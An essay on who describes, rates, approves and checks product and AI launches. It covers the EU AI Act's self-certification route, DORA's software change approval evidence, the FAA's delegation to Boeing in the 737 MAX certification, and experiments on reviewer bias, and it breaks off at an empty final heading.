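# What happens when teams approve their own AI systems

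## Who describes, rates, approves and checks a launch

A launch review is how an organisation decides whether to release a new product, or a change to an existing one, to its users. Companies review launches for privacy, security and legal compliance, and AI companies also review them for the dangers of the models themselves. In many organisations one group supplies the facts about the product and another decides whether to release it, but in others the team that built the product describes it, rates its risks and approves its release.

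A review involves several different jobs, and whether it protects anyone depends on which of them the team controls. In an invented example, a job site wants to add a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about a vacancy, asks them a few questions, and gives the employer a short summary of their answers. A product team of eight people built the feature, and the site wants it live before the autumn hiring season.

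### The steps of a review

The review starts with a description of what the system does, for whom and with what data. The team nearly always writes it, because at that point nobody else knows the product well enough. But a privacy specialist could write it after interviewing the engineers, or an outside tester could do so after using the chatbot for a week. The wording matters because everyone later in the review works from it. "Answers applicants' questions" and "summarises applicants for employers" are both true of this chatbot, but they lead readers to expect very different risks.

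Screening comes next. It is the first decision in the review, and it determines whether the launch is risky enough to need a full assessment. The team may screen the launch with a checklist, a specialist unit may read and sort every description, or a regulator may set the threshold in advance for everyone. A mistake at this stage is hard to notice later because a launch judged harmless skips most of the remaining steps.

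In a full assessment, someone rates the risks by listing what could go wrong and estimating how likely and how bad each item is. For example, the chatbot might misstate the visa rules for a job or write less detailed summaries for applicants whose English is weak. European data protection law has its own written version of this exercise, the data protection impact assessment. Someone also chooses safeguards. Engineers tend to do that because they know what they can build by autumn, but a security unit may insist on a standard set, and a large customer or a regulator may impose one.

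The residual risk is the risk that remains once the planned safeguards are in place. Someone has to approve the launch by accepting that risk. Approval is a decision that applicants will bear some chance of harm so that the site can offer the feature, whereas the rating is an estimate and can be wrong. A product manager, a committee of executives or, as with new aircraft, a public authority can make this decision. AI labs have set up various bodies and named various executives to make it.

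Two jobs remain, and organisations under time pressure can easily neglect both. The first is to verify that the safeguards exist, since a content filter in the plan may be missing from the version that ships. The team can test for it, a security unit can repeat the test, and an outside firm can try to bypass the filter. The second is to review complaints and incidents after the launch and judge whether the rating was sound. The team can do this, as can a specialist unit, an auditor, or an outsider such as a regulator or a researcher.

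### Four arrangements

Different parties can describe, rate, approve and check a launch, so "the team reviews its own launches" may mean several different things. Four terms distinguish the main possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who judges the risks | Who decides on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The team that builds the system | Open: the team or someone else |
| Self-approval | Usually the team | The team |
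| Delegated approval | Often the team | A delegate, within limits, using authority that the approving body can take back |
| Independent review | People who neither built the system nor report to those who gain from its launch | Open: the reviewers, or someone who reads their assessment |

Of the four, self-assessment and independent review concern who judges the risk, and the other two concern who decides whether to launch. Either way of judging the risk can be combined with either way of deciding. If independent reviewers write a thorough and damning assessment of the chatbot, but the product team may read it and launch anyway, the company still has self-approval.

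Delegated approval and self-approval also overlap, because the delegate may be the product team itself. The approval is still delegated if someone else set the limits and can withdraw the permission. A body that never checks how the team uses the permission won't find a reason to withdraw it.

A person is independent if they did not build the system and do not report to someone who gains from its launch. The second condition is easier to overlook. For example, a colleague from the neighbouring team who did not build the chatbot is still not independent if both teams answer to the same head of product, whose bonus depends on the autumn launch.

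### The three lines

Large organisations often describe this division of labour with the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the people who run the business, here the product team and its managers. The second line is the people who oversee the business's risks or help manage them, such as compliance, privacy and risk management staff. The third line is internal audit, which checks the organisation's controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks.

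The model began in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", and the IIA later dropped "of defense" from the title. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, a new version replaced the earlier paper on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new version keeps the core structure.

In the earlier paper, last updated in 2024, the IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they support management's decisions. It also allows one team, or even one person, to hold first-line and second-line roles together, and it leaves responsibility for managing risk with the first line throughout. So a company can follow the model faithfully and still let product teams approve their own launches.

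Approval by internal audit would be harder to reconcile with the model. Internal auditors are independent because the board hires and fires their chief, they have free access to people and data, and they take no management decisions. They also do not vouch for activities they were recently responsible for. An auditor who cleared the chatbot in September could not give the board an independent opinion on that clearance in December. The model therefore places internal audit after the decision, or beside it, to check how well the other two lines do their work.

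Norman Marks, a writer on governance and risk, thinks the 2026 wording has made the model's second line less clear. The 2013 version gave examples of second-line functions, including compliance, quality and inspection. The new version gives no examples and refers to roles that provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that an information security department does all that and also runs its own controls, so it seems to belong to two lines. Marks doubts that the model now changes any board decision. That may be too harsh, but the vagueness matters for launch reviews. A privacy engineer who spends a year with the chatbot team, helps to design its safeguards and then "challenges" them fits the new description of the second line, despite reviewing their own work.

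*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) was an early attempt to apply the scheme to AI companies. Schuett suggested that internal audit could engage a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, before or after a model's release. The red team would check whether the first two lines had identified all the relevant risks, so it would test the review as much as the model. According to Schuett, most big technology companies already had internal auditors, but those auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. Research labs still had to introduce internal audit.

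### Certifying oneself to the law

All of this concerns who decides inside a company. People often confuse it with the separate question of whether the company may certify itself to the state or must first let an outside body examine the product.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, for points 2 to 8 of the list, which cover everything except biometrics, the provider follows "internal control", which involves no outside body.

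*Annex VI* sets out three checks for internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes the outside route, in which a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state, examines the quality system and the documentation instead. Providers of biometric systems may choose either route if they have fully applied the official technical standards. If they have not, or if no such standards exist, they must use a notified body.

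A system assessed through internal control must be assessed again if it is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission can also require outside assessment for systems under points 2 to 8, but in doing so it must consider how well internal control prevents harm.

A provider can also leave the high-risk regime one step earlier, by screening its own system. Under the Act's *Article 6*, it may judge that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares the ground for a human assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. The provider's description matters a great deal here too, because the Commission's checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk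 AI systems*, starts from the intended purpose "as specified by the provider". The Commission has tried to limit abuse of this. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*, reads the draft guidelines of May 2026 as ruling out narrow descriptions and disclaimers where people will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both routes. It changed the rule on conformity assessment only for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, and left internal control for points 2 to 8 unchanged.

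Providers who use the exemption must enter the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed to drop that duty. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that providers would have an incentive to "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The European Parliament and Council kept the registration but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to name the countries where they offer the system or summarise their grounds for treating it as not high-risk, so a journalist or a rejected applicant who looks it up can learn which condition the provider relies on, but not the reasoning. Providers must still write the full assessment before the system goes on sale, and national authorities can ask to see it.

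Nobody can say yet how well any of this works, because the high-risk rules don't apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027, or to AI in products covered by other safety laws until 2 August 2028.

The Act leaves almost entirely to the company the choice of who does the work inside it. Annex VI refers to "the provider" without naming a department. The provider's quality system must set out who is responsible for what, but the provider picks the people. A company on the internal-control route may have a strict review unit with a veto over every launch, while a company with a notified body's certificate may let its product teams decide everything the certificate does not cover.

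### One chatbot under each arrangement

Suppose the job site's chatbot has the fault mentioned above. It writes less detailed summaries for applicants whose English is weak, and employers pass over those applicants. The team has not noticed, because all eight members tested the chatbot in fluent English.

Under self-assessment, the team fills in the form and a committee of executives decides. The team describes a chatbot that "answers applicants' questions and passes on their replies", and rates the risk as low. The committee can refuse, and it has less at stake in meeting the autumn date than the team does. But its only information about the chatbot comes from the form, which won't include any fault the team hasn't found. An alert member might ask what "passes on their replies" means, but otherwise the launch goes ahead.

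With self-approval, the product manager signs the same form that afternoon. This saves the company perhaps two weeks, but the launch is no longer reviewed by an alert committee member. If an engineer on the team has doubts about the summaries, no one outside the team has to be told.

Under delegated approval, the committee might let product teams approve chatbots themselves, as long as no output reaches a person who makes a decision about the user. Employers read this feature's summaries, so it plainly falls outside the limit and should go to the committee. But the team applies the limit, using a description it wrote itself. If the team gets this wrong, the committee can catch the mistake only if it checks. If it reads ten of the two hundred launches each quarter, picked at random, it has a one in twenty chance of seeing this one. If it does see it, it can withdraw the team's permission,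 which it could not do under plain self-approval.

For an independent review, the site sends the chatbot to a unit that reports to the board. Two reviewers write pairs of invented applications with the same qualifications, one in fluent English and one in clumsy English, and compare the chatbot's summaries. They find the fault in three weeks, and the autumn launch is delayed. If neither reviewer had thought to test for language, they would have missed the fault, as the team did. They also need the team to explain the system and give them access, so much of what they know comes from the team. Unless the reviewers have a veto, an executive must still decide whether the repaired chatbot is good enough.

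The chatbot is equally unfair to applicants at the start of each of these reviews, and in each one somebody at the company accepts the residual risk on the applicants' behalf. The site is also legally the provider no matter who signs. It might argue that a summary only prepares the employer's own assessment and register the chatbot as not high-risk, but that argument fails if the summaries amount to profiling. If the chatbot counts as a high-risk recruitment system, then from December 2027 the site certifies it by internal control, whether the site signs off after three weeks of independent testing or after one afternoon.

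## The case for letting teams approve their own work

The job site's team could have approved its own chatbot in an afternoon, but would have launched it with a fault that two outside testers needed three weeks to find. Many experienced engineers would still let the team decide. They argue that the team knows the product better than any reviewer, that reviewers are few and slow, that people take more care over results they have to live with, and that a company can catch and undo most mistakes after launch. If all of this is true, a committee delays the launch by weeks and adds very little safety.

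How much of the case for letting teams approve their own work holds depends on the product. Software companies have tried self-approval on changes they can reverse in minutes, and the US government has tried something close to it on aircraft.

### The premises and their weak points

The engineers who built the chatbot know which tests they skipped and which parts of the code they don't trust, but a committee member reading a form doesn't. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a Google research programme on how organisations build and run software, argues against central approval boards because their members may be too far from a change to understand its implications.

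But the team's knowledge is mostly about how the product works, and a launch can go wrong because of what the product does to people the team has never met. Eight fluent English speakers had no idea what their chatbot did to applicants who weren't fluent. Even if the team does know the most, that is only a reason for it to describe the system and rate its risks, which is self-assessment. Someone else can still decide whether to approve it if the team can explain what it knows in a reasonable time, so the argument supports self-approval only where that knowledge is very hard to pass on.

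The argument that reviewers' time is scarce is easier to accept. A large software company changes its products far too often for a committee to read everything, and Meta has made this argument about its own reviews. A committee that tries will delay changes or approve them without proper scrutiny. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied how financial firms review changes to their technology and found that review boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they saw. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) reports that at some firms the board did not reject a single change in 2019. These figures make it hard to assume that the boards were catching much, though teams may have held back their worst changes because they knew a board would look at them.

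A company with too few reviewers could, though, review only its riskiest launches. Someone would have to identify those launches, and if the teams did it themselves, whether a risky launch got reviewed would depend on their judgement. Delegation also needs reviewers, and a committee with too few people to review launches probably has too few to check how teams use their permission to approve them.

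Letting teams approve their own work also gives them ownership of it. A developer who gets called at three in the morning when a change fails has a good reason to test it first. If a board has to approve the change, the developer may count on the board to find the problem while the board counts on the developer. But ownership only has this effect for harms that come back to the team. The team hears about an outage within minutes, but an applicant whom an employer passed over because of a thin summary never calls anyone. And a manager whose bonus depends on an autumn launch will feel the effects of a delay much sooner than those of a fault the team missed.

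The argument depends mostly on whether a mistake can be reversed. If the site can switch the chatbot off in a minute, a wrong approval may do less harm than a three-week delay. This holds only if somebody notices the fault and switching the product off ends the harm. Switching off a faulty hiring tool doesn't give rejected applicants the jobs they missed. Some products can't be recalled at all, such as an AI model whose weights the developer has published.

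### Software changes

Routine software changes are among the best candidates for self-approval. They are usually small, and the team can test them automatically and often restore the old version quickly. Many companies still require a change approval board (CAB) or a senior manager outside the team to approve each change before it goes live. The usual alternative is peer review, in which a colleague reads and approves the change. When that colleague is on the same team, the team is approving its own work, although no developer approves their own change. Regulators often require "segregation of duties", meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change. DORA recommends peer review partly because a teammate can meet that requirement.

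The best-known evidence comes from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who led the DORA research. They drew on about 23,000 survey responses from people at more than 2,000 organisations, reached through mailing lists, social media and referrals, so the sample was not random. study-notes' *Management Practices for Software* lists the four arrangements the book compares: outside approval of every change, outside approval of high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process.

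The researchers asked about four measures of performance: how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases changes, how quickly it restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes fail. Teams that needed outside approval did worse on the first three, and their changes failed no less often. The book, as quoted by sysdesign-wiki, calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". The researchers found no significant correlation between performance and requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better.

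DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps* report again found that outside approval was associated with worse delivery performance, and it found no evidence that more formal review was associated with fewer failures. One possible explanation is that when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which contain more that can break. DORA tested this explanation and reports that its data supported it.

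The batch explanation doesn't quite fit the earlier result. If boards lead to bigger batches and bigger batches fail more often, teams with boards should have higher failure rates, but *Accelerate* found no such difference. Perhaps boards stop some bad changes and cause about as many by slowing everyone down. Boards may instead have no effect on failures, and the surveys don't show which is true.

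A separate survey by the analyst firm Forrester points the same way. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability, better business results or fewer failed changes, but effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. The evidence therefore counts against making a board review every change, but it doesn't show that companies can do without control over changes.

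There are several reasons not to infer cause and effect from these findings. DORA points out that companies often add approvals after their systems have become unreliable, so poor performance may lead to boards as well as result from them. A bank running forty-year-old software is likely to have both a board and slow releases, but the software may be what slows the releases. The same respondents described their approval process and their team's performance, and people who resent a board may describe both negatively. If companies with riskier changes are more likely to set up boards, an equal failure rate might even mean that the boards are helping.

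The surveys' definition of failure matters more for launch decisions. A change counted as failed if it degraded the service and needed a fix. The job site's chatbot would have written unfair summaries all autumn, but its launch would have counted as a success because the chatbot would have stayed online and answered questions promptly.

DORA's advice is also more cautious than its headline finding. DORA recommends peer review backed by automated tests and constant monitoring, with teams flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. It still gives the board a say in important decisions that trade speed to market against business risk. Even the people who most want boards out of routine approvals would have someone senior decide whether to accept a serious residual risk.

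### How the FAA delegates certification

Aircraft are a much harder test of this argument. The manufacturer's engineers know the design better than anyone in government, and the government is short of reviewers, so those two premises hold. But a mistake in an approved design can kill several hundred people before anyone notices it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must approve every new aircraft design before airlines can use it. It has relied on manufacturers' own staff for part of this work for more than 50 years, and other countries' regulators delegate too. The current American scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005 and came fully into force four years later. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic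 staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes how it worked at the time of the MAX:

1. The FAA authorises a company to act for it. The company sets up a unit of its own employees, then called authorised representatives, who judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and appointed and managed them itself.
2. The company writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the aircraft complies. The FAA decides which plans and documents its own engineers will assess and which the company's unit may approve. It is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety.
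3. Company engineers run the tests and write the analyses. On delegated items, an authorised representative decides whether the evidence is good enough.
4. The FAA is supposed to review the unit's work according to risk. If the aircraft meets the standards, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
5. The FAA can remove a representative who performs badly. It rarely does, and in one earlier case it took more than three years from its first concerns to end a designee's appointment.

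This delegated approval can also include self-approval. Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*, reports the Inspector General's concern about engineers who worked on a design for Boeing and then approved it for the FAA.

The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because it has few engineers and because aircraft have become more complicated. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee the company's 1,500 representatives across five aircraft programmes.

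The 2005 reform also changed whom the representatives answered to. Previously, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, the company appointed them, and they dealt with the FAA through its managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency's specialists. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and thought the new system had removed that check. The earlier arrangement fitted the ownership premise, because designees were personally responsible for their judgements and had something to lose by getting them wrong.

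US commercial aviation looked very safe until 2018. The FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year, and one passenger was killed in that period. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) accepted that the FAA had historically had an excellent safety record.

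This record is a good argument against the view that delegation must quickly end in disaster, but it is weaker evidence for ODA, which was fully in place for only about half of those 20 years. The figures also reflect the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and they cover US airlines, so they exclude both MAX crashes, which happened abroad. There had been warnings before the crashes. In 2013 regulators grounded Boeing's 787, another aircraft developed under ODA, after battery fires. In 2015 the Inspector General reported that the FAA had no sound way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee ODA companies, and that the agency's findings often concerned paperwork errors rather than serious hazards.

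By 2017 the FAA planned to move more of its effort from checking designs before certification to auditing them afterwards. Three unions that represented its staff objected a month before the FAA certified the MAX. They argued that later audits were unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that by then large numbers of aircraft would be carrying passengers. Both points count directly against the premise that errors can be caught and reversed.

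### What happened with the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. False readings set MCAS off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

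The FAA was cautious at first. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Two of the safety analyses that covered MCAS show how this went. In April 2015 the FAA kept approval of the analysis of the stabiliser, the movable tail surface that MCAS controls, for its own engineers. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted the submission and delegated approval of the analysis to Boeing. The FAA also kept approval of the analysis of the automatic flight controls until January 2017, when it rejected a version because some information needed correcting and, in the same step, let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA was right to keep both approvals, but it gave them to Boeing in the last few months before it certified the MAX in March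 2017.

The FAA also lacked facts that Boeing had. The House Committee describes several:

- **The slow test pilot.** In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unprompted, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. Several authorised representatives knew of it, and none told the FAA.
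- **The redesign.** In March 2016 Boeing's programme managers approved a change that let MCAS act at lower speeds and with more power over the stabiliser. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA office to let the company take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it either.
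- **The doubts inside Boeing.** In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. In 2016 another raised concerns about repeated activation, and colleagues concluded that it broke no requirement. Neither concern reached the FAA.

The authorised representatives often had no duty to pass this information on. For example, no rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, and the committee acknowledges that some of the omissions broke no regulation. A representative could do the job as written and approve a compliant document without telling the regulator the most important fact about it.

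Boeing and the committee also disagree about how Boeing described the software. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times over several years and had called it "new". The committee accepts that the FAA received such information, but objects that Boeing sent it in pieces to different FAA offices, in a form that hid its importance.

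The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, reached a similar view. It thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special paper on its unusual use of the stabiliser, and that this paper would probably have exposed the danger. The FAA's files on the MAX contain 88 such papers, none specifically about MCAS.

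In November 2016, when certification work was at its height, Boeing also surveyed its representatives about pressure. Among respondents, 39% said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. Of all respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both Boeing's expert and the FAA's representative.

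Just over 520 people took part, about a third of the unit, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measured perceived pressure, so it can't show how many people approved something they shouldn't have. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, instead stressed that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. Both figures can be true, because many employees knew where to complain but were afraid to.

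### Reform since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can steer an aircraft without a pilot's command, including how the system works and how it might fail. It bars the FAA from delegating the assessment of critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. New members of a large manufacturer's unit need the FAA's approval, and each has an FAA adviser to contact directly. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the Act also allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on these staff. In February 2021, the FAA announced that Boeing would pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that involved such pressure.

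If these provisions had been in force in 2016, Boeing would have had to disclose the redesign, and the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption before delegating the safety analysis. Pressure is harder to prevent by law. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit in a way that left less room for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The panel also found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture.

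The FAA has kept delegating to Boeing, but under tighter control. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines, partly over an allegation that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member believed did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Later that month the FAA gave back some of Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which clear individual aircraft for flight. It had taken that authority away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so that FAA inspectors would keep inspecting aircraft themselves.

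The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of the 14 recommendations from its 2021 audit as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule for changed products so that it deals properly with new technology in an old design, such as MCAS in a 1960s aircraft.

### Whether delegation failed or its supervision did

One reading of the MAX is that delegation was sound and the FAA supervised it badly. The Special Committee to Review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), which the Transportation Secretary set up after the crashes, took a favourable view of the delegation system and recommended keeping it. A lot of evidence supports this reading. Under its own rules, the FAA had reason to keep the review of a novel, safety-critical system, but it delegated the analyses anyway. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign because it affected flights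 they took part in, but they didn't tell the offices that needed to know. Keeping a decision in government also doesn't guarantee a good one. The House Committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one over lightning protection on the 787.

The opposing view is that delegation creates a conflict of interest which supervision can't remove. Boeing paid the representatives, controlled their careers and kept a clock in a programme conference room counting down to its milestones. The OIG concluded in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which makes it hard to blame the outcome on a few people who ignored the rules.

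Weak supervision explains the decisions of 2016 and 2017 better, since the FAA could have kept the analyses and chose not to. But delegation was one reason supervision was so weak. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they had been so little involved in it. An agency that hands over most of its work for years has fewer people who can tell when the remaining work is going wrong, which worsens the shortage that justified delegation.

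Nobody has compared the safety of delegated items with that of items the FAA kept, so the two effects can't be properly separated. The House Committee investigated only Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities panel observed that other manufacturers did not seem to have the same power to accept certification plans, so Boeing may be a poor guide to delegation in general.

An FAA signature on the final analyses probably would not have prevented the crashes either. When the agency reviewed the MCAS documents after the first crash, it concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment. If an FAA engineer had kept responsibility for approving the stabiliser analysis in December 2016, someone at Boeing would still have had to tell that engineer about the redesign and the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond.

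## What makes an approval a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an approval that hardly depends on whether the launch is safe. If an FAA engineer had signed the stabiliser analysis without knowing about the redesign, many people would have called that approval a rubber stamp. People often use the term to insult whoever signed, but it works better as a description of the approval itself.

This can be expressed as a number. Discriminating power is the share of unsafe launches a review stops, minus the share of safe launches it stops:

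discriminating power = (unsafe launches stopped ÷ all unsafe launches) − (safe launches stopped ÷ all safe launches)

A review that stopped every unsafe launch and no safe ones would score 1. A review that approves everything or refuses everything scores 0, because its verdict doesn't depend on the product. Statisticians use the same measure for medical tests and call it Youden's index.

### Why approval rates don't reveal it

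Suppose a company has 1,000 launches a year, of which 50 are unsafe, and could send them through either of two reviews.

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe launches stopped, of 50 | 40 (80%) | 3 (6%) |
| Safe launches stopped, of 950 | 19 (2%) | 57 (6%) |
| Launches approved, of 1,000 | 941 | 940 |
| Unsafe launches approved | 10 | 47 |
| Discriminating power | 0.78 | 0 |

Both reviews approve about 94% of launches. About 1% of the launches that review A approves are unsafe, compared with 5% for review B. The rate was also 5% before review, so with review B the company has delayed 57 safe products without learning anything about whether the rest are safe.

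The approval rate depends mostly on how many safe launches are approved, because there are 19 of them for every unsafe one. In this example, the power of a review that approves 94% of launches can be as high as 0.99 if its 60 refusals include every unsafe launch, or slightly below zero if they include none. The Financial Conduct Authority's finding that boards approved more than 90% of major changes therefore doesn't show whether those boards were useful.

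The measure counts all unsafe launches equally, so a unit that catches 40 misleading privacy notices and misses one lethal product still scores well. It also can be calculated only once someone knows which launches were unsafe, and for real products that may take years.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a team expects a strict review and fixes every fault before submitting a launch. The reviewer then correctly approves every launch. Discriminating power can't be calculated because there are no unsafe launches to divide by, and the reviewer's record looks the same as that of someone who signs without reading. The two reviewers would respond differently to a faulty launch, but the company can only find that out by submitting one. The difference matters in practice because a team that discovers nobody reads its files has less reason to keep fixing faults before it submits them.

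A reviewer might also never refuse a launch but always add conditions. The company could then count a launch as stopped if the team has to make a substantial change before release. A reviewer who makes the job site's team repair its chatbot's summaries, and asks other teams only to correct a typo, has stopped only the chatbot. A reviewer who demands the same new warning label from every team has stopped safe and unsafe launches alike, and scores zero. The label may still help users, but the company could make it a standing rule without needing a reviewer. Conditions of either kind achieve nothing if the team ignores them and nobody checks.

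An honest reviewer may lack the knowledge to see a fault. They may read every page, take no orders from the product manager, and approve the chatbot because nothing in the file mentions applicants with weak English. If most unsafe launches have faults of this kind, the approval is a rubber stamp even though the reviewer did nothing wrong, because the applicants get the same thin summaries they would get if the reviewer had been careless.

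### Four routes to the same signature

Ignorance is one of four reasons a reviewer can approve unsafe launches as readily as safe ones. For example, an FAA official let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual three hours after a redesign that nobody had mentioned to the official. Time pressure is a second reason, because a reviewer with twenty files to clear by Friday may miss a fault that an extra hour would have revealed.

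The other two, concealment and self-serving judgement, are easy to confuse. In concealment, someone knows about the fault and hides it. A reviewer making a self-serving judgement has the facts and enough time, but interprets the facts in their own side's favour and sincerely believes the conclusion. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their explanation of this "moral seduction theory" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

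All four produce the same signed form, but they need different remedies. Better information and training help against ignorance, and more reviewers help against time pressure. Fines and dismissals may deter concealment, but they do little about self-serving judgement, because people who believe their own verdict don't expect to be punished. The routes also combine, since one person's concealment leaves the next person ignorant.

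### Experiments on conflicts of interest

It is hard to tell from a real-world approval whether the reviewer was biased or lying. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tried to separate bias from lying.

The first involved 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, with five years' experience on average. Each read five invented cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle, and decided whether the company's accounts complied with those rules. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's.

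The gap of eight percentage points isn't large, but it appeared under almost no pressure. The auditors had no real client and didn't have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reasons to be on their guard, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Working out the right accounting themselves before judging the company's version, rather than afterwards, made no significant difference.

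This experiment shows that the auditors' verdicts depended partly on whom they were working for. We can't tell from it how many bad accounts they let through, because the cases had no agreed answers.

The other two experiments had a benchmark, a $14 million valuation of a fictional company by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. In each experiment, 112 paid volunteers, most of them young, played the company's buyer, its seller or an agent advising one of them. Everyone read the same information. The agents first advised their own side and then gave the researchers a private valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as they could. They earned a bonus if their valuation came within $3 million of the panel's.

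In the second experiment, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They had a reason to be accurate and no client to impress, so they probably believed these figures. They also knew that their role had influenced them, but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

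The researchers expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased, but found no significant difference. In the third experiment, they paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients, with some never meeting them. Sellers' agents' estimates still averaged $16.5 million and buyers' agents' $11.3 million, and personal contact had no significant effect. When offered a bet on their own accuracy, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

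Each of these experiments spread 56 agents over six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or personal contact. Volunteers who price an invented company also differ greatly from engineers who clear a product they have spent a year building, although the engineers have more reason to be partial. If the main result carries over, working on the team's side can be enough to bias a reviewer, so the job site can't make its reviewer impartial just by taking away the launch bonus.

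### When the paperwork stands in for the result

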